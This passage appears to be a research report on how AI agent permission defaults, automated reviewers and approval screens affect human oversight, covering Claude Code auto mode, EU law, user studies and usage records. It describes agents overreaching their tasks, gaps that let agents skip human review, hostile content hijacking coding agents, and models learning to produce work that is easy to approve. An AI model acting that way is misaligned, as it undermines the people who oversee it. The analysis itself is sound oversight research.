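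At the online shop, an agent could therefore rewrite the refund calculation without any check beforehand. By default, the reviewing model would block it from deploying the new version to customers, approving its own pull request, or merging one that no person had approved, which keeps the colleague's review in place.

But the default rules also let the agent send changes straight to the main code, without a pull request. If the firm has set GitHub to reject such changes, the colleague still has to approve the fix. If approval is only an office custom, the agent can skip it without breaking any of the reviewing model's default rules.

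Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, though Claude still asks when the user's instructions clearly call for it. For example, the agent may now decide whether refunds should round up or down without asking the programmer. No permission prompt would have covered that choice, so counting prompts would miss this loss of human oversight.

### What still stops for a person

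Some requests reach a person even in auto mode. The user or an administrator can write a rule that always forces a prompt, which Anthropic calls adding "a human checkpoint" when the rule covers pull requests or sending code to a shared repository. Organisations can also require approval for particular tools that connect Claude to other services. The user must also decide whether to allow the agent's first attempt to read files outside the project folder.

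If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Customers can't change these limits. A dangerous action that the reviewer wrongly allows doesn't count towards either limit.

Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review". The reviewing model treats these as reasons to block an action. However, Claude Code doesn't store them as permanent rules, and it may lose a limit when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

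Anthropic has turned some prompts into automatic refusals so that unattended work can continue. On November 3, it added a check that asked the user before a command sent their account email address over the network. Six days later it replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal for a narrower set of commands, partly because scheduled runs had been stopping to wait for an answer. If the agent tries to delete certain critical folders in auto mode, Claude Code now waits two minutes for an answer and refuses if none comes. Both changes reduce human involvement, but the refusals still prevent the action.

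### How customers can reverse the default

An individual can return to Manual mode with a keystroke or make it the starting mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes two main options for administrators. They can make Manual mode the default for the whole organisation, but employees can still switch to auto mode without a confirmation prompt. To prevent that, they have to use the second option, which is to disable auto mode entirely. A firm that wants its programmers to approve each action therefore can't rely on the default alone.

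The screen where a user approves Claude's plan also favours automated review. If auto mode is available, the first option is normally to approve the plan and continue in auto mode, and the second is to approve the plan but review each edit. Users often push back on plans, but accepting the first option removes most later prompts.

Anthropic gives organisations similar controls in Cowork. Automated approval is rolling out as the default on Team plans. On Enterprise plans, new tasks still start with manual approval, except in Cowork's Chrome side panel, where they already start with automated approval. Administrators can change the starting mode or remove the automated option. By default, employees can't permanently allow Cowork to make changes through connected services and must approve the tools that do so for each task.

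Claude Code has a more cautious default for health-care organisations. It starts in Manual mode if the customer has applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, though Auto mode remains available. A developer can therefore vary the default with the customer's circumstances while selling everyone the same models.

Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace human review of sensitive operations. This is sensible, but to follow the advice a user has to know which operations are sensitive before starting the task, and the default also applies to users who haven't read the warning.

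### Defaults compared

These defaults differ in how often they ask a person, and also in when they ask.

| Product | What happens if nobody changes the settings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | AI reviews most actions outside routine file edits | November 2026 |
| Cowork on Enterprise plans | A person approves actions, except in the Chrome side panel | Late 2026 |
| Codex | A person answers requests to go beyond the sandbox | June 2026 |
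| ChatGPT chat mode | A person approves each action that involves a permission | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent mode | The agent uses its remote browser with no permission settings | June 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | The agent works alone, then a person starts the test workflows | 2026 |

The entries for OpenAI's products come from Michael and Roesner, and OpenAI may have changed the settings since their tests. Claude Code's default changed twice in the four months after they finished testing, so a table like this goes out of date quickly.

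Ranking these products by their number of approval prompts would be misleading. GitHub's agent doesn't interrupt the programmer, but others can still reject the pull request it returns. ChatGPT's agent mode doesn't prompt the user for approval either, and it can reach a real email account, where a sent message can't be taken back.

The defaults are also weak evidence of actual behaviour. Automated review would add a check for the Claude Code users who were already bypassing permission checks, but remove one for anyone who had carefully read every prompt. Finding out how common each case is requires records of what users do.

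### What European law requires

Developers and their customers won't always be free to choose how much oversight to keep. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or deciding who receives public benefits. Others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Article 14 therefore covers an agent that ranks the shop's job applicants, but not one that fixes its refund page.

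The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or specify what the deployer should do.

Overseers must be able to reject an output, stop the system, understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

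These legal duties generally do not require a person to approve every output. A provider could probably use automated review for routine decisions if people could follow what the system was doing and intervene in time. An approval button might not be enough if the screen gave reviewers no realistic way to spot a mistake. Because the duties concern whether oversight works, the share of mistakes reviewers catch matters more than how often they are asked for approval.

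These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 therefore didn't constrain the changes developers made to their defaults in 2026, though some developers may have been preparing for it.

Responsibility can also move to the customer. If the shop turned a general-purpose agent into a system for ranking job applicants, it could become the provider under the Act and take on the duty to design for oversight. The agent's original developer might have chosen the defaults without that use in mind.

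The Act doesn't protect the jobs of the people who did the work before. It also sets no minimum number of overseers, except for biometric identification. A firm could replace a recruitment team of ten with an AI system and one overseer, as long as that person could oversee the system effectively.

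## Controlled experiments: how approval designs change what people catch

Whether one overseer can do the work of a team depends on how many mistakes that person catches. In 2026, several researchers measured this in experiments with AI agents. Most of the experiments changed what people saw or which decisions reached them, so the results are mainly about how design affects human checkpoints.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

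When Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, its main evidence about human reviewers came from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers answered permission prompts while coding in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about this decision. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

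Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while the automated reviewer blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89%). Anthropic also reports how often just one of the two caught it, which is enough to calculate the full breakdown.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers were less likely to reject commands the reviewer missed (5%) than commands it blocked (15%).

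Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands early on. Some of the decline may also be a selection effect, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

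Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands from these sessions the automated reviewer would have blocked, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The experiment also tested only one kind of screen, a prompt showing a single command to someone trying to do other work. It is good evidence that these prompts were a weak human checkpoint, but we can't infer much from it about a colleague who reads a finished pull request.

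### When people write their own rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, and seven were "overreach", Yan's term for actions that went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

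One group approved or denied every action. For another group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant. The last group began by writing a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each kind, participants chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

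| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but that doesn't explain the result, because the differences were slightly larger among participants recruited earlier.

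Per-action approval blocked about six percentage points more than automated review. Yan didn't test that difference, but the published intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so the study can't establish which was better.

The rules offered little protection because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. When prompted about overreach, rule-writers approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the per-action group. Some of that gap is probably a selection effect, because anyone who had written "never" wasn't asked. But rule-writers let more overreach through even when the actions their rules blocked are counted. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants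 reported high control under all three designs, so feeling in control didn't indicate how well they were protected.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the per-action group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that call raises the share of overreach blocked to 68% for per-action approval and 60% for automated review. Other approvals are harder to defend. Rule-writers approved 24 of the 56 prompts about things they had said beforehand the assistant should never do.

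### Why the two studies disagree

People caught about one in seven dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, while Yan's per-action group blocked six in ten overreach actions. A likely reason is that bad actions were rarer in Anthropic's experiment, where testers saw one bad prompt in a session that could run past 50. In Yan's, seven of the 18 actions were overreach. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people monitoring for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as the monitoring goes on.

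Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", and gave them nothing else to do, while Anthropic's testers were trying to write code. Yan's prompts described each action in plain English, whereas a command can be hard even for a programmer to interpret. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

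The disagreement about automated review arises because Anthropic's reviewer blocks what it flags, while Yan's could only refer flagged actions to the participant. Yan's reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, but participants approved 46% of them. If it had blocked what it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 actions that the job required, including the user's ride to the airport. How much an AI reviewer protects people therefore depends on whether the developer lets it block actions or only ask about them, as well as on its accuracy.

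### Do better screens help?

An approval prompt can be accurate and still omit information the user needs. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent instead puts raw invoice data into a file and asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user sees no sign of a problem in the prompt.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on cases like this. They assigned 80 volunteers, 20 to each screen, and every volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

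| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's overall consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

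The last screen spelled out the consequence in a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", but left people to judge whether that broke their instructions. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Spelling it out made no difference in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

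The better screens had drawbacks. People took twice as long to decide with the last screen as with the simplest one, and they rejected more legitimate requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than would be normal in real work. If only 1% were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, then for every thousand requests, people using the last screen would stop about three more unsafe ones than people using the simplest screen, and reject about 58 more legitimate ones. People would probably also become less suspicious if nearly every request they saw was legitimate.

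A Microsoft project, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), had less success. It included three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The team then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

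Supervision also appears to help when people are willing to stop the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervision made people less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often avoided them by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves the work unfinished.

### The irony of automation

Each participant spent an hour or less in these experiments. Months of supervising AI may make people worse at it, which would be more worrying. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is happening and that current products contribute to it.

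The experiments start from a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on an irony of automation. Machines take over the routine work and leave people with the hardest part, which is watching for the unexpected. People also lose the practice they need to do it well. A better machine makes both problems worse, because the person has to intervene less often.

Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents fit this pattern closely. Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than they can review them. They fall back on shortcuts, such as approving anything that sounds fluent. Over time they do less of the underlying work themselves and get worse at recognising mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train models on users' approvals, tired users could teach those models to produce work that is easy to approve. They present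 this feedback loop as a risk, but don't show that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues' best evidence for lost skill is a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies at several medical centres. They cite it as a sign that people get worse at recognising abnormalities after working with AI. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period might account for part of the effect. The software also only pointed things out to the doctor, which makes it closer to a Copilot-style tool than to an agent.

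The evidence about agents is more direct, but it suggests only that people review agents badly, not that they used to do it better. Two of the shortcuts come from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers also co-written by Passi. Developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks that weren't aimed at finding them.

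People sometimes skip review by choice rather than through inattention. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low, and some had decided that a task wasn't worth reviewing. That can be a sensible use of time, but it becomes a problem when someone misjudges the stakes or when an employer believes that a careful review took place.

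The evidence for short-term loss of attention is fairly good. Overseeing agents may plausibly also erode skill over months, but the evidence for that comes mostly from other fields. Decline over time can't be the whole problem, because Anthropic's testers caught little even at the start of their sessions.

### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share responsibility for oversight. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's, or ask them what assumption their approval rests on. They could also group related actions so that a person reviews a complete piece of work, and leave checks that need no judgement to software. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also assign reviewers who don't benefit when the work is approved, and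 drop output targets that penalise careful review.

Asking reviewers for approval less often might help by itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewer fatigue and finds that a moderate amount of review gives the best results. This finding comes from a simulation and still needs testing on real people.

Mitchell and colleagues' most practical proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer finds them, as airports do with baggage screeners. Anthropic's experiment did much the same, with one planted command per tester. A firm that did this would learn how often its reviewers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to discipline them.

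Their suggestion to ask reviewers about assumptions has had a proper test, with confusing results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh (a different Ghosh), Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with a planted error. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify a plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who considered changes, but not reliably less often than those who got no questions. But in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than people who got no questions. The study concludes in favour of questions about assumptions, but its results are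 too inconsistent to support that.

### Is automated review the better remedy?

If people miss most dangerous commands and redesigned screens help only somewhat, the obvious reply to Mitchell and colleagues is to let software review commands instead. Software doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught 800 commands that people approved. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions without asking anyone, violations across two small AI models fell from 110 to 13 in 240 runs designed to provoke violations, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 214 to 206 in another 240 runs.

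Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their remedies include automated checks. The experiments support automated review for prompts about individual commands, and fewer prompts might leave people with more attention for decisions that need it.

Automated reviewers also make mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, found that it missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported when it was unclear what the user had permitted. People also have the most to contribute in these cases. For example, whether to buy travel insurance depends on what the traveller wants, which an AI reviewer can only guess.

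Some of the protection credited to automated review may come from better models. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test whether hostile content could take control of coding agents. With automated review turned on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. But only 0.09% succeeded against them with no permission checks, so automated review had almost nothing left to prevent. OpenAI's model did worse with automated review (5.8%) than Anthropic's did without it. In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the approval design, which fits the explanation that capability determines how much human approval is needed.

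Automated review could also worsen Bainbridge's irony. If software settles almost every case, the few that reach a person will be unusual and difficult, and that person will have had little recent practice. None of these experiments tested this. A good test would have people work with automated review for weeks, then compare how well they and people who had been reviewing all along handle the cases it refers to them.

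### How strongly do defaults affect choices?

Research outside AI has found that defaults can have large effects. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when donating was the default. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. A 2019 meta-analysis of 58 default studies found that defaults had a fairly large effect on average, but the size of the effect varied a lot between studies.

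The choices of the group without a default suggest what people prefer when nothing nudges them. Yan's rule-writers also chose without a preselected option. They let the assistant go ahead in only 7% of rules, compared with 81% for "ask first" and 11% for "never". So there was little initial demand for full autonomy, at least among people outside software. But they made these choices before they had answered any prompts, when "ask first" had not yet required any effort from them.

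Permission settings also differ from organ donation because a manual default keeps reminding people that they could change it. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about certain commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts push users towards always allowing actions. In 80 of those reports, users had turned the prompts off. An automated default rarely interrupts people, so they have less reason to reconsider it. If so, a default that removes human approval would last longer than one that requires it, even among people who would be equally happy with either.

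None of the agent experiments randomly assigned people to different defaults. A developer could do so by starting some new users in manual mode and others in automated mode, and making a third group choose a mode.

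## Usage records: how much people delegate in different products

Without an experiment that assigns people to different defaults, the next best evidence is developers' records of how people use their products. These records cover months of real work by very large numbers of users. The main weakness is that users chose the products themselves.

### The same output from two products

The Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, contains the closest test of whether product design changes how much people delegate. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions with conversations in its chat app and Cowork, which it treated as one group. A Claude model sorted the transcripts by their main output, such as a blog post, a translation or an app, and scored Claude's autonomy in each from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme").

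Autonomy here means how many of the decisions the user leaves to Claude. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes this from automation. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole task, but autonomy is low because the text largely determines the answer. A request for a website leaves Claude far more to decide. Because the score concerns decisions, a session with many approval prompts could still score high.

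Average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and it was higher for 26 of the 31 outputs compared. About a third of the gap arose because people made different things in Claude Code, and the rest, roughly 0.25 points, because they delegated more when making the same things. When people produced a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

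Claude Code sessions also tend to use stronger models. Anthropic's Opus models handled 54% of them, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its mid-range Sonnet models. The company concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

That conclusion is reasonable, but Anthropic describes the adjustments for output and for model separately. If two thirds of the Sonnet gap also came from greater delegation on the same outputs, about 0.17 points would remain after both adjustments, though the true figure could be higher or lower.

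The size of these gaps is also hard to judge. In November 2025, according to Anthropic, the average conversation in the consumer app scored 3.4, and requests about software and about managing everyday life both averaged 3.5. The products therefore differ much more than these two very different kinds of request do. But the scale has no natural unit, so a gap of 0.37 points can't be converted into a share of decisions. Anthropic checked its scoring against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and claims only that the scores are directionally accurate. The scoring model might also rate Claude Code higher because its transcripts are full of commands and file edits, which can look autonomous even when the user specified them.

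### Different people, different products

Selection effects could explain part of the gap. Someone who writes a blog post in Claude Code may keep notes, earlier posts and a style guide in the project folder, and therefore need only one prompt. Someone in the chat app might supply the same information over 13 exchanges. Both may make the same number of decisions, with the Claude Code user making them before the session. Other people may choose Claude Code because they don't want to be involved. The users also differ by gender, as women who answered Anthropic's survey used Claude Code for a smaller share of their sessions than men in similar occupations did.

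Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, gives an idea of how much such differences can matter. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert in the subject, each prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for novices. Most of this difference disappeared when Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Each of the four steps from novice to expert then added 9% to the number of actions, or about 40% in total. The gap between Claude Code and chat might shrink in the same way if Anthropic adjusted for as many differences between users.

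In the same study, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. When Claude made most of the planning decisions as well, it took about 16 actions per prompt, twice as many as when the user controlled execution. The study left out sessions without a person present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so it probably overstates how much people decide across all uses of the product.

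*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with similar results, which compared two products from another AI company, Perplexity, on matched tasks. The more autonomous product, Computer, did substantially more of the work for its users than the search product did, and users attempted a wider range of tasks with it. Matching the tasks removes one source of selection bias, but the people who choose each product may still differ.

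A stronger test would compare the same person's work in both products. Anthropic could probably do this, since it already samples up to 20 sessions per survey respondent across its apps. If people who use both delegate more in Claude Code when making the same kind of output, differences between users couldn't explain the gap. For now, the records give moderately good support for the first link, but they don't show how much of the gap the design causes.

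### Automation rose, then fell

If agents were steadily leading people to delegate rather than collaborate, the automated share of use should keep growing. The Economic Index has tracked this share since early 2025. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth or only gives feedback on the results. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user is learning, working through a task with Claude, or asking Claude to check their work.

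Anthropic reports separate figures for its consumer app, Claude.ai, and its application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to Claude.

| Data from | Claude.ai, automated | Claude.ai, augmented | API, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not measured |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | No large change | Slightly higher than in November | Sharply lower than in November |

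In the August figures, automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) give two possible reasons in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Better models may have needed fewer corrections, or users may have become more confident about handing over whole tasks. The researchers think the reason matters for employment. If models can do more, they may displace the people who did those tasks, but if users are learning to delegate, workers who adapt well could earn more.

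Three months later, augmentation was ahead again. Claude's models hadn't become worse, so capability alone doesn't predict this change. In the January edition, Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Anthropic didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, product design led people to delegate less, the opposite of what critics worry about.

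Part of the rise and fall may come from changes in measurement. Anthropic classified the August conversations with a newer model than it had used for the previous edition. When Appel and colleagues reclassified them with the older model, the automated share was 45% instead of 49%. Anthropic says that such changes usually have modest effects, but this four-point difference is as large as the whole fall between August and November, when it changed the classifying model again.

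People were also moving between products. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic reports that coding was shifting from Claude.ai to the API, largely because Claude Code sends its requests through the API. If a programmer who used to paste whole tasks into the chat app switches to Claude Code, the remaining Claude.ai conversations will look more collaborative, even though nobody has begun to collaborate more. The mix of tasks on Claude.ai was changing too. Over the same winter, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

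In February 2026, people who had signed up to Claude at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, and more likely to work through them with Claude. This could mean that people learn to collaborate with experience. But early adopters were unusual to begin with, and the records don't include people who tried Claude and left.

The June edition, still the latest on Anthropic's dashboard in mid-November, focuses on outputs and autonomy scores. The published shares for Claude.ai rose by only four points overall between January and November 2025 and changed little over the next three months.

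### What API records leave out

The high automated share in the API is limited evidence that firms are removing people from their processes, because each record in Anthropic's API sample is a single request with its response and isn't linked to the requests before or after it.

Suppose the online shop's software sends each refund claim to Claude and gets back a recommendation. Anthropic would classify the request as automated. The API records would be identical whether a clerk reads the recommendation and decides or the software pays the customer immediately, because any human review happens in the shop's own system.

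Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates human involvement in nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on the API. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes mistook a message that an agent was merely analysing for a person supervising it. But Anthropic also acknowledges that someone may review the results later without Anthropic being able to see it. The true share of actions with a human checkpoint could therefore be above or below 73%.

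The same study found human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore do the least checking during the tasks that are hardest to check, though a firm could still review the finished work.

Because of these limits, the sharp fall in API automation in February 2026 doesn't show that firms had brought people back into automated processes. By then Claude Code made up a large share of the API sample, so the figures combined firms' unattended software with programmers working interactively.

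### Same agent, different workplaces

Of the other developers, OpenAI has published the most comparable data. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI or were paid by it, measured how far three groups had moved from ChatGPT to Codex by June 2026. Output tokens are the tokens the AI generates.

| Group | People who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex users who ran several agents at once in a week |
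|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% | 36% |
| Outside organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 33% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% | 89% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what models can do, people would use the same model similarly wherever it was available. Usage differed greatly between groups that could all use Codex, which is good evidence that capability isn't the only explanation. But because these groups had access to the same product, the difference isn't evidence for the role of product design either. The workplace seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use Codex, and in early 2026 it ran training sessions to spread the tool. Codex's share of output in departments such as legal and recruiting rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month. But AI company employees aren't typical workers, and better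 tools may have contributed to the increase.

Token counts can also misrepresent ordinary users, because a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the total. Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. The products also overlap, since 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges used an external tool and about 40% of Codex exchanges didn't.

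People gave Codex bigger jobs over time. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. An AI model estimated these times, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) warns that they show a direction, not exact values. Part of the rise could come from heavier use, since someone who sends more requests has more chances to include a long task.

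The heaviest users of agents have little time to watch them work. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use recently each had agents running for a combined 71 hours in an average day. Over an eight-hour working day, that is almost nine hours of agent work for each hour of the person's time. These employees can review results or respond when an agent asks for help, but they can't follow each step. The median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours.

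### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so users had to opt out of it.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work done between one prompt and the next. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is a plausible form of oversight, and programmers can often test or undo what an agent has done.

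Still, at an interruption rate of 9%, experienced users let about ten turns pass for each one they stop. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical information, while 17% were because Claude was slow or doing too much. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

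The increase in automatic approval could also be a selection effect. The study included only people who had signed up since September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show whether their use of automatic approval changed.

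The longest Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled or because people returned from holiday to more limited work tasks. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. Long unattended runs were therefore a small part of how people used Claude Code, although an agent can do the most during these runs before anyone checks on it.

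Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. How often Claude stops to ask depends on the product's design as well as the model, since auto mode discourages such questions.

### Did users or the default move first?

Before Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, many people had already reduced their own checkpoints. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, up from 93% in an earlier report cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

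Users' settings show the same pattern. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code in the terminal had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as allowing any Python code. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these percentages refer to all users or only to those who had written rules, so the share of users who had given Claude nearly unlimited permission to run commands could be between about a quarter and a half.

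The obvious interpretation is that users' demand for delegation shaped the product's design, rather than the design steering users towards delegation. People took extra steps to avoid a default that required their approval, and Anthropic then gave everyone something closer to what these users had chosen. A study that simply compared products could mistake an effect of users' preferences for their cause.

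The other interpretation is that poor design drove people away from oversight they might otherwise have kept. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they didn't object to every checkpoint. Engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, had been turning off permission checks because they were tired of prompts, so Gusto adopted automated review to stop this. Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports of trouble partly to uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Someone who writes a rule to allow all Python commands may not realise how much access that gives.

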